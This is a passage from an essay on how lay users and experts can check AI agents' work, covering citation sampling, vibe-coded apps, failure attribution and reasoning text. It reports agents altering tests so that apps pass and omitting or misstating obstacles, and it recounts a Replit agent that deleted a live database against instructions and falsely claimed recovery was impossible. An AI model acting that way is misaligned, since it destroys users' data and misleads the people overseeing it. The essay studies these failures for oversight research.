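One might reply that nobody needs to open every link, just as an accountant can test a sample of invoices. Suppose a report has 50 citations, 5 of them bad, and the reader opens five at random. The probability of missing every bad one is

45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48 × 42/47 × 41/46 ≈ 0.58

so the reader finds nothing wrong 58% of the time. Opening more links helps, but how much depends on how many are bad:

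| Bad citations among 50 | 5 checks miss them all | 10 checks | 20 checks |
| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 58% | 31% | 7% |
| 12 | 24% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 25 | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Sampling looks more useful when we apply the table to the error rates found in the audits. About 12 in 50 claims from the best model Onweller and colleagues tested were unsupported, and a reader who checked five would find at least one of those 76% of the time. With a model that gets half its citations wrong, a reader who checked five would almost always find a problem. As with the traveller's receipts, a small sample can expose a widespread fault but will probably miss a single error.

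The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises a bad citation after opening it. If the reader recognises only half of the bad citations they open, the chance of finding none of 5 rises from 58% to 77%. A bad citation is easier to miss when its link works and leads to a page on the right topic, because the reader has to look for the specific claim and notice that it is missing or different.

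The reader can do better than checking a random sample by opening the links that the conclusion depends on. For the heat pump, those are the links supporting the two prices and the amount of electricity. But the report has no bad citations, so all three would pass, as would the other 47. The homeowner needs to find out what period each price covers and whether a newer one exists. For gas, they can check their latest bill, which shows the current price of 7 cents. Someone who asks a research product about a medical treatment has nothing comparable at home, so they would depend on the report to state which years and kinds of studies the subagents searched, and which studies they couldn't open.

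## Software written by agents for people who cannot read code

A program's code records nearly everything about what the program will do, whereas a research report can leave out searches that found nothing. The computer follows the code itself, so the code is a more exact record than any agent's summary. Many products that write software let the user open the code, so it meets the first two conditions for checking, that a step is recorded and shown. It fails the fourth condition for people who have never learned to program, because they can't interpret it.

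People who cannot read code now make their own software. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman without programming training who needed an app to manage school trips for herself and her colleagues. She wrote a specification, had Google's tool generate the app, tested it and got its bugs corrected, all in Romanian. The paper concludes that the tool still makes significant mistakes but can give non-programmers the apps they need without expert help. However, this is only one person's success, and the paper's first author had previously written her apps.

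"Vibe coding" originally meant accepting AI-written code with little inspection. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), the term now covers most software development by conversation with an AI system, whether by professionals or by people who have never programmed.

### What a teacher can find by using the app

Suppose a teacher asks an agent for a similar app, in which parents sign in, pay for trips and enter medical notes about their children. (The faults in this example are invented.)

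| Fault | Does ordinary use reveal it? | Check that needs no code |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The "add pupil" button does nothing | Yes, at the first click | Click it |
| The total for a trip is wrong | Yes, if she adds up the payments | Add them up |
| Any parent can open any child's medical notes | No, because the teacher may see all the notes anyway | Sign in as a parent and try to open another child's page |
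| Deleting a trip also deletes its pupils' records | Only once somebody deletes a trip | Delete an invented trip with invented pupils |
| Two pupils with the same name share one record | Only once two such pupils enrol | Enter two |
| The agent changed a test so that the app would pass it | No | None |

The teacher could find three of the hidden faults without reading code, but only if she thought to look for them. Even then, the check for medical notes wouldn't be conclusive, because an app can hide the link to another child's page and still send the notes to anyone who requests them directly.

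The last fault involves tests, which are small programs that programmers write to compare what a part of the app does with what it should do. When a test fails, an agent can correct the app or change the result the test expects. Either way, the agent can truthfully report that all tests pass.

Faults in access rules are common. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the publicly available vibe-coded applications it examined, and rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. Many of the vulnerabilities let people see or change things they shouldn't, let them in without properly checking their identity, or treated visitors' typed text as commands. The figure covers vibe-coded applications in general, so it doesn't show whether non-programmers' apps are worse. Asking for software that is ready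 for real use was one of the two most effective remedies, but a lay user who makes that easy request can't easily confirm that it worked.

### One line that the teacher cannot read

The fault with the medical notes might come from a single line of code:

`if user.signed_in: show(pupil.medical_notes)`

The correct version has one more condition:

`if user.signed_in and user in pupil.parents: show(pupil.medical_notes)`

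The teacher knows that parents should see only their own child's notes, so she has a standard for judging the line. If someone translated that line as "anyone who has signed in can see every child's medical notes", she would object at once. She would also need to find it among thousands of others.

Even people who can program often don't read the code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) analysed about 500 accounts in which researchers described how they check AI-written code. In 52.8% of the accounts they ran it to see whether it worked, and in 19.4% they read it. Only 2.8% mentioned a set of tests. In *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026), the most common check, apart from running the code and plotting the results, was whether it "looked right". Several students skimmed it for the elements they expected without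 following the logic. They could at least recognise a missing element, which the teacher can't.

### Explanations in plain language

If interpretation were the only obstacle, a faithful translation of the code would remove it. Virk and Liu (2025) came close to testing this in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. They asked 10 people in marketing, sales and business development, none with professional experience of programming or data science, to each review eight AI-written analyses of a television maker's sales data. Participants saw the results and an explanation of the method, but no code. The researchers had corrected the explanations by hand wherever they did not match the code.

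The researchers also made participants unusually careful. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, participants had to restate the method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Even so, participants did not consistently catch any of the flaws, and everyone missed some of the serious ones.

Five of the 10 participants noticed that one analysis tested only $1,000 when it was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200. Most overlooked that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although spotting this takes knowledge of marketing rather than statistics. Participants were better at spotting wrong steps than missing ones.

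In a second survey, 18 participants reviewed new analyses set out in separate steps. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps now noticed the single price, compared with four of the nine who also saw two alternative methods for each step. The alternatives seemed to help on four other tasks, but not because participants recognised a better method among them. With nine people per version, these differences are only suggestive. The analyses came from Llama 3.1, an outdated model, so today's agents would make fewer such mistakes, but people wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of those that remain.

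Several of Virk and Liu's participants wanted to see concrete data instead of a description of the method. ColDeco, an older spreadsheet tool discussed in *Co-audit* (2023), provides something like this. It splits an AI-written formula into helper columns, each described in ordinary language, and summarises rows so that users can find the ones that need a closer look.

Suppose the teacher wants a spreadsheet in which the first child from each family pays $40 for a trip and any brother or sister pays $20. The agent writes `=IF(COUNTIF(B:B,B2)>1,20,40)`, where column B contains the surnames. The formula charges $20 to everyone whose surname appears more than once:

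| Pupil | Helper column: pupils with this surname | Price charged | Correct price |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Ana Popescu | 3 | $20 | $40 |
| Ion Popescu, Ana's brother | 3 | $20 | $20 |
| Mihai Popescu, no relation | 3 | $20 | $40 |
| Elena Radu | 1 | $40 | $40 |
| Total | | $100 | $140 |

The prices charged add up to $100, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the error. The helper column shows that the agent counted surnames instead of families, and a teacher who knows that Mihai is not Ana's brother can see why that's wrong. According to Virk and Liu, earlier work found that such helper columns made it easier for people to diagnose errors.

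An app builder could let users check access rules, much as they would check a column of numbers, by opening a sample parent's account and listing every record it can reach. If the list included 200 children's medical notes, a user who can't read code would see the problem without an explanation.

### Questions before the work starts

Another way to help users is to settle more of the details in advance. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested a "plan mode" for an AI agent in Excel. The agent asks clarifying questions and proposes a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps, which the user can edit before the agent changes the workbook. Each of the 24 participants did one task with plan mode and one without. The tasks included creating a household budget and choosing a holiday from a table of destinations. The researchers excluded beginners, so all the participants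 used spreadsheets regularly and knew formulas.

Participants directly answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. With plan mode, they stated 14% of their requirements after seeing the agent's edits, compared with 41% without it. In Norman's terms, the questions led people to form intentions at a level where they otherwise had none, which they could then compare with the workbook. The agent could have asked the teacher how to tell which pupils are siblings.

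The plans got less attention. Only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan, including two who edited it directly. The final workbooks had similar features with and without plan mode. The tasks had no single right answer, and the study did not measure how many errors people caught. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, also kept technical detail out of the plans to make them readable. "Calculate the price for each pupil with the sibling discount" would be an acceptable step in such a plan, but it would hide the surname mistake.

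### When knowing the subject helps

These experiments seem to conflict with a much larger study. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, users in software-related occupations achieved "verified success" 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The gap was larger between apparent novices at the task, at 15%, and people with at least intermediate knowledge of it, at 28% to 33%. In this study, an accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules the program must enforce counts as an expert.

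Virk and Liu's marketers also knew their subject, yet often failed to use that knowledge. The two studies measured different things, however. Anthropic had an AI model read each transcript and judge whether the person had accomplished what they set out to do, based on evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit approval. If the teacher's app works and she says thank you, the session can count as a verified success even if any parent can read the medical notes. Knowing the subject evidently helps people get what they ask for, but the study doesn't show whether it helps them find problems they didn't think to ask about.

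The expertise ratings may also exaggerate the gap. They depend partly on whether the user corrects the agent or the agent corrects the user, so a session that went badly could have made the user look less knowledgeable.

People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, leaving most of the technical choices to the agent. A typical session had about four exchanges. In each exchange, the agent took around ten actions and wrote 2,400 words on average.

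### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Coding agents originally relied on users to approve these actions one at a time. Claude Code users approve nearly all the requests, and many have turned off some or all of them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some commands to run without asking. Most of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python. Because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, such a rule permits almost anything, which a lay user could hardly guess from its wording.

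According to a jc-aiwiki summary of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, the share of sessions in which users let the agent approve all its own actions doubles with experience, to over 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to stop checking every step and instead watch for signs of trouble.

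That is a sensible way to supervise an agent if the user can recognise trouble. A lay user can switch off the requests as easily as a programmer can, but lacks the programmer's skill at spotting problems. The choice may matter less in future because in October Anthropic began making automated checks the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and teams.

### "Read 4 files"

Users who supervise an agent by interrupting it need to see what it is doing. In early 2026, Claude Code stopped naming the files the agent was reading and instead showed counts such as "Read 4 files", and many users objected.

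Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended the change on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He wrote that the first version ran for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, while the current one often worked for minutes, hours or days. Users complained that the resulting output overwhelmed them, so the team showed less by default and put the rest behind a setting. Staff had tried the new display for over a month, and he said most users preferred it.

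One critic, a chief technology officer, wanted to see the file names only for the first few seconds. Several unrelated parts of a large company's code may contain files about "payment", and the names would show whether the agent had started in the wrong part. Others asked what anyone could do with knowing that the agent had read two files. Cherny replied that the display should still give people some understanding of the work. He changed the detailed setting to show file names without everything else, and promised better output from subagents in the next release. In another post, he said the product hid the model's reasoning text because most people don't look at it.

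Nobody measured how many errors the file names had helped people catch, and people who like a display rarely join a discussion to say so. Still, the critics' argument is convincing when the users are programmers, who know what the files contain. Four names such as `auth_middleware.ts` would be little more useful to the teacher than "Read 4 files". But she could understand a list of her own documents that the agent had changed or deleted, because she named them.

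### A missing file that nobody mentions

A programmer can sometimes discover from the code that the agent failed to do part of the job, but a lay user depends on the agent to report it. Suppose the teacher asks for an app that includes the school's allergy list, but the agent can't find the file. It builds the app anyway, enters "none" for every pupil, and reports that the app is ready. The screen looks the same as it would for a class without allergies.

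OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions. Because the instructions are part of Codex rather than the model, people who use the same model in another company's app builder may not benefit from them. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers also complained of tasks ending too soon, though OpenAI believes some of these testers missed last-minute improvements.

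The teacher can protect herself by looking up a pupil she knows is allergic to nuts. Like the helper column, this works because it replaces a question about the code with one about a person she knows.

### A deleted database and a false claim about recovery

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service that advertises software creation "entirely through natural language". Lemkin runs a community for software entrepreneurs and knew more about the software business than most lay users. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he complained after about a week that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and false reports, and had lied about a test. The agent also created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

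Then he found that the agent had deleted his company's live database, even though he had told it not to change anything without permission. Tom's Hardware dates the discovery to the ninth day of the project. When he confronted the agent, it appeared to admit "a catastrophic error of judgement". Like the agent's earlier statements, this admission was not independent evidence, but the missing data and a public apology from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

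The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, because Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and the agent had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

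A lay user could have questioned this claim without reading any code. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's own documentation, which says that a rollback includes "any database changes". The passage refers to the user's development environment, so they might still have doubted that it applied to a live database, but it would have been a good reason to try a rollback. Reading the app's code would not have helped, because the code describes what the app does when it runs, and the agent carried out the deletion while building the app.

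Lemkin had also tried to impose a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. He complained in a post that users of such services had no way to enforce one, and seconds later, by his account, the agent violated the freeze again. Masad said Replit had since automatically separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases requires the least of a lay user, who doesn't have to notice a dangerous command or know that a rollback exists.

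## Finding which subagent caused a failure when the full record is available

Most of the users described so far either lacked part of the record or could not read it. The developers of a multi-agent system usually have neither problem, since they can log every message and tool call and know what the entries mean. Complete disclosure is still not enough, because neither experts nor AI models reliably identify from the log which subagent caused a failure. Researchers call this task failure attribution.

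### A hotel room for the wrong night

Suppose a user forwards an invitation to a workshop in Leeds on "Tuesday 04/05/2027" and asks for a hotel room for that night. The orchestrator divides the job among three subagents. A reader extracts the date, a booker reserves a room, and a checker confirms the reservation. In Britain, 04/05 means 4 May, but the reader takes it for 5 April.

| Subagent | What it received | What it did | Does its own record look right? |
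| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reader | The invitation | Returned "5 April 2027" | Yes, unless someone notices that 5 April is a Monday |
| Booker | An instruction to book the night of 5 April | Reserved a room for 5 April | Yes |
| Checker | The date 5 April and the hotel's confirmation | Reported that the dates match | Yes |

The booker and the checker did what the orchestrator asked, so someone reading their logs will find that neither made a mistake. The wrong date also appears in all three records, so where someone first notices it is poor evidence of where it came from. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, add that a later agent sometimes corrects an earlier error, so an error in the log may not have caused the failure.

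Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause by a counterfactual. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let *τ* be the actual run, and let *τ*ₜ be the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step *t* had acted correctly. Step *t* is a decisive error if

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*ₜ) = 0

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest is the decisive error. If the reader had given the right date, the booker would have reserved 4 May and the checker would have confirmed it. The run would also have succeeded if the booker had reserved 4 May despite the wrong date, but that step came later, so the reader made the decisive error.

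### When two errors interact

The definition works less well when two subagents make mistakes. In one version of the example, the checker's instructions also include comparing the reservation with the invitation, but it skips this step while the room can still be changed for free. In another, the checker has no such instruction, but the booker chooses a hotel in Leeds, Alabama.

| What someone corrects | Misread date and skipped comparison | Misread date and wrong Leeds |
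| :- | :- | :- |
| Nothing | Fails | Fails |
| Only the reader's error | Succeeds | Fails |
| Only the other subagent's error | Succeeds | Fails |
| Both errors | Succeeds | Succeeds |

When the checker skips the comparison, correcting either error would save the booking. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the reader is to blame because its error came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the failure to a later component if that component is explicitly responsible for catching the mistake and misses it, because the run was recoverable until then. Under that rule, the checker is to blame. Two developers could therefore agree on everything that happened and still name different subagents.

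In the wrong-Leeds example, no single correction would save the booking, so no step is decisive by Zhang and colleagues' definition. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system that allows for such cases. Where feasible, the system replays a failure while varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If it can't isolate a cause, it labels the failure "multi-cause or unknown".

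Other failures contain no harmful action, because the agent left something out. For these, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) labels the point where the agent gave up. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't show developers when the agent should have done the missing work.

### How long experts take, and how often they disagree

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes of expert time per failure. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels.

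Incomplete logs explain some of the uncertainty. The Who&When logs record each agent's output but not the instructions and context it received. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the 184 failures from such logs. They built their own dataset of 220 failures that included the inputs, and their experts still disagreed. Agreement between the experts' first-round labels was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

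*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) found much less agreement. Three specialists, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three specialists, and 56.1% were marked by only one. The disagreements often came from different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. For example, one specialist might expect a web search first, while another thinks it is fine to start by writing code.

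These specialists had more room to disagree than the Who&When annotators, because they could mark any number of steps and had no rule for choosing among them. Even so, if experts with the full record can't agree on which step was wrong, a lay user who can't trace the failure to one step may not have overlooked anything.

### What AI models find in the same logs

In Zhang and colleagues' original tests, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the decisive step. On the longest logs, accuracy in naming the step was close to zero.

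Performance has improved much since then. Luo and colleagues reran ten earlier methods and compared them with their own, CoLFA. CoLFA works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive details, such as a number that appears in several steps, to select which steps to examine. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it identified the right agent in 69.6% of the Who&When failures (128 of 184) and the exact step in 46.2% (85 of 184).

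Longer runs remain much harder:

| Failed runs | Average steps | Right agent | Exact step |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 8.7 | 71% | 52% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | 51.6 | 66% | 33% |
| LongRCA, a newer collection | 156.0 | 52% | 24% |

All the figures in the table are for CoLFA. One of the earlier methods did slightly better on the hand-built systems, finding 36% of the steps. The last row exaggerates the effect of length because it comes from a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which did not receive the correct answers to the tasks, whereas the models tested on Who&When did. Stronger models may do better on all three.

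How a model reads the log strongly affects whether it finds the step that caused the failure. When Luo and colleagues gave Sonnet 5.5 the whole log and used the simplest method, it found the exact step in 2 of the 58 hand-built failures. It found the exact step in 17 with another method that also used the whole log in one pass but guided the model's reasoning. Since the log was the same, the amount disclosed can't explain the difference.

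Chen and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure more directly by removing information from their own logs. With the full record, an AI agent that could search the log named the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When it had only the outputs, without the inputs or the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting it re-run parts of the failed job raised its accuracy on steps to 33%. The fuller record evidently helped a lot, but even with re-runs the agent was wrong about the step in two thirds of cases. When it had the full record but not the correct answer to the task, which users normally don't have either, it named the right step in 26% of cases.

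What a "full" record contains can also vary. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide enough evidence. Some logging tools record calls to models and tools, while others also record messages between agents or the permissions an agent had. In the hotel example, a log of tool calls alone would contain the reservation for 5 April but not the message that gave the booker that date.

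### Are the scores too low or too high?

In and colleagues argue that tests that accept only one cause for each failure make models look worse than they are. When they ran models several times and combined the answers, the models' rankings of suspicious steps were much closer to the experts' than random rankings were. On a measure where 1 means the same ranking as the experts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-built systems and 0.79 on automatically assembled ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. This is a fair criticism of the exact-step scores, but a ranked list gives a developer several steps to check, and a lay user would have to judge each of them.

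Some high scores are misleading too. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that small models trained on one benchmark's labels located 99.7% to 100% of its errors. The models had learned to use the point where the agent's reasoning text stopped as a clue. When the researchers added text after that point, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

Researchers can avoid disputes over labels by planting errors. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replayed successful runs up to a chosen step and then inserted a mistake. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* kept only the mistakes that turned success into failure, which left 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. These labels fit the counterfactual definition well, although a run with one planted mistake is simpler than one in which two subagents go wrong on their own.

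### What builders want to see

The people who build these systems disagree about how much of the record anyone should see. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 early adopters at a large technology company, all of whom had built a multi-agent tool and used it at work. Eight had technical roles and five had roles such as product manager or designer. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (Naik, Toombs and colleagues, 2025), which appears to draw on the same interviews, names the company as Microsoft. Participants in that paper described errors that spread from one agent to the next and agents that kept exchanging messages without making progress.

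For debugging, the builders wanted a lot of detail. One wanted to know what an agent knew each time it made a decision, because that was where corruption could happen. Another said developers should "see the inner workings rather than hide them". For users, several builders preferred summaries, evidence that the system works, and a clear statement of its limits. One remarked that products usually come with a list of what they can do, but very rarely one of what they can't.

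Naik and colleagues note that these aims can conflict. Details meant for developers may overwhelm users, as participants testing Magentic-UI found with its logs, while a summary meant for users may omit what an auditor needs. In the hotel example, "I booked one night in Leeds" is a good summary for someone who trusts the system, but it leaves out the date, the one detail that would have let the user catch the mistake.

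One builder said people usually don't care about transparency until something unexpected happens. This suggests keeping the full record but opening it only after a failure, much as Norman proposed for agents in the 1990s. That would suit a developer whose program has stopped working, but it would not help the hotel guest until they noticed the wrong date, perhaps on arriving in Leeds on 4 May.

The interviews are better evidence of what builders believe about users than of what users need. Every participant had at least intermediate knowledge of generative AI, and the researchers did not test whether summaries or logs helped anyone find an error.

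### One fly, one frame and two prompts

In July 2026 the research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, a field study by Passi and Singh of experts who check agents as part of their job. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. *The Oversight Fallacy* divides oversight into auditing a finished run, monitoring one in progress, and steering the agent before it starts.

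In the auditing example, the agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a small light on and off by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. If three flies moved at 8, 10 and 12 millimetres per second (invented figures), the group average would be 10, the same as the middle fly's speed. The agent's actual results were similarly close enough to the correct ones to pass the test. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

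No one would have tried to attribute a failure in this case, because the run had not failed. The reviewers needed to know that their field expects a separate average for each fly, and why the variation between flies matters. A lay user who read the same log might well think one typical fly was a sensible choice.

In another task, the agent had to decide from video when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or swinging. As a first check, the lead researcher plotted the left and right front legs. The legs should alternate, so if the plotted lines did not, something had gone wrong. But some errors would leave the plot looking normal. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the code will still run.

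This example shows which signs an expert would look for during a run, but not how well experts catch errors as they happen, because the team did not watch its agents continuously and examined their work afterwards.

Whoever steered the agent had to decide how much to tell it. A minimal prompt contained the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but cost more to run with the maximal one. The project's supervisor also worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. Someone who just wants the work done would welcome having the solution in the prompt, but they would have to know the method well enough to write it down.

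Passi and Singh describe one laboratory and don't report how many errors its members found or missed. The team was looking for failures in tasks it had designed, which gave it a standard that most people who delegate work don't have. Passi was also an author of the interview study, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The accounts support the limited conclusion that experts with access to detailed records still needed time and knowledge of the method to judge an agent's work.

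### Knowing that the booking is wrong

None of these studies tested lay users, so their implications for lay users are an inference. Even if experts struggle to find the decisive step, it doesn't follow that lay users can't check a multi-agent system at all, because a person can cross Norman's gulf of evaluation without knowing what caused a failure. To find the cause, they would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if one subagent had acted differently, and no display of the actual run shows that alternative.

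To spot the error, the hotel guest needs only the confirmation for Monday 5 April and the invitation for Tuesday 04/05. They can then reply, "The workshop is on 4 May", which corrects the date for all three subagents even if the guest doesn't know which one misread it. This works better than asking the system to try again, because the subagent that misread the date might make the same mistake.

Finding which agent caused an error can take much more work than checking the result. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five agents tried to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. A user could check the answer with a list of birthplaces and a map, but might have to read the whole log to learn which agent had made a mistake.

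Sometimes the user does need to know more about the cause. The reader's date may also have gone into a train ticket and a calendar entry, and a guest who corrects only the hotel booking would still travel on the wrong day. If the user wants a refund for a room they can no longer cancel, it also matters whether their request was unclear or the system misread it. An AI system may be able to help with this coarser question more easily than with finding the exact step. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports near-human agreement on whether an agent or a faulty test task was to blame for a failure, when a model could run code to investigate. Weaker models tended to blame the task and defend the agent plausibly, so a user who received such a verdict might wrongly conclude that their own request was at fault.

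Passi and Singh suggest that novices may need automated alerts and simplified summaries, and that users should be able to click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They did not test these ideas. In the hotel example, a useful link would lead from "Monday 5 April" to the words "Tuesday 04/05/2027" in the invitation and list every other booking that used the same date. The guest could then correct all the bookings without knowing that a reader, a booker and a checker were involved.

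## Reasoning text that users can see but not read correctly

In the hotel example, a developer could trace the wrong date to the reader, the subagent that read "04/05" as 5 April, but it is harder to find out why it did so. The log contains the invitation the subagent received, the date it returned, and perhaps several sentences in which it seems to work out the answer. Products such as Cowork show users something similar as the agent's reasoning. These sentences are in plain English, but that isn't enough to meet the fourth condition for checking, that the user can interpret a step, because people misjudge how a model uses such text and the text often omits what influenced the answer.

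### The computation, the text and the summary

A subagent built on a language model splits the invitation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list that may contain thousands of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic transform these vectors, using values set in training, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation to get the next one.

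A reasoning model writes tokens in this way before it starts on the answer. In the hotel example, the text might read "The date is 04/05/2027, so the workshop is on April 5". These words become part of the input for everything the model writes next. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as carrying a computation's state from one cycle to the next, and distinguishes that role from what the tokens mean to someone reading them as English. A reader can learn almost nothing from a phrase that greatly affects the computation.

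Most users don't see the full text:

| | What it consists of | Who can see it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Computation | Arithmetic on vectors | Developers can record the numbers, but nobody can fully interpret them |
| Full reasoning text | Every token written before the answer | The company, evaluators it gives access to, and anyone running an open-weight model, whose trained values are public |
| Displayed summary | A shorter account of the text | Users, if the product shows it |

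According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, no setting returns the full reasoning text. A different model summarizes the reasoning, and Anthropic's current models omit even this summary unless the programmer requests it. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes reasoning steps that always contain an encrypted record but may have an empty summary. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing users only summaries. OpenAI's open-weight models do provide the full text, as its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

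"Chain of thought" is the usual technical name for reasoning text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) accepts that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold this text. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. The paper recommends giving access to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers, which would help lay users only indirectly.

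These documents cover the interfaces for programmers, and the companies' own apps may show more of the reasoning or less. But a user who opens the reasoning in an app is probably reading one model's summary of another model's text. If the summary for the hotel booking reads "Identified the workshop date", the guest can't tell whether 4 May appeared in the full text.

### Which sentence made the difference?

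*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell how a model uses its full reasoning text. The researchers gave 15 school maths problems to two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which both solved all of them correctly. They then split each reasoning text into sentences and worked out which earlier sentences a later one depended on.

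To do this, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the later sentence again. They had turned off the random element in the choice of tokens, so only the deletion could change the result. If *M* is the model, *q* the problem and *S* the set of all the sentences before *t*, then *t* depends on an earlier sentence *c* if

*M*(*q*, *S* without *c*) differs in meaning from *M*(*q*, *S*)

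Another AI model rated how similar the two versions were, and the researchers used only the clear cases. They reviewed 200 of its ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

The researchers then asked 80 people 50 questions each. Each question showed the problem and the reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to choose the marked sentence whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin after the removal.

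In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model would have continued with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. A reader might well choose the marked sentence that restates the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres, but the model probably didn't need it because the problem already contained those facts.

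Participants answered 29% of the questions correctly on average, when guessing would give 25%. The best score was 48%. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time. Taking longer over a question did not help. People with a scientific or technical education, people who used AI more often and people who expected to do well scored no better than others.

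Accuracy was 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% on Qwen-3's. Since 21% is below chance, Qwen-3's wording seems to have drawn readers towards the wrong sentences. But each model supplied only about 25 questions, so the gap may partly reflect which sentences the researchers happened to pick.

The participants came from Prolific and didn't need a technical background, so they were closer to lay users than the technology workers in many studies of agents. However, all had a degree, and 68 of the 80 had come across reasoning text before. There is little reason to expect people without degrees to do better. Lay users may also find reasoning text more misleading than code. The teacher with the school-trip app knows she can't read code, but someone reading fluent English has nothing to warn them that they might be misreading it.

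However, the test covered only easy maths and two models that are now old. It also looked only at how one sentence affected another, and that effect may not change the answer. With or without the crucial sentence, the model could still have calculated that James runs 540 metres a week. Someone who misjudges which sentence mattered can still notice a false statement. If the hotel guest saw "the workshop is on April 5" in the reasoning, they could correct it immediately. People can therefore check the statements in reasoning text against what they know, but they can't rely on their reading of it to explain where an answer came from.

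### What the text leaves out

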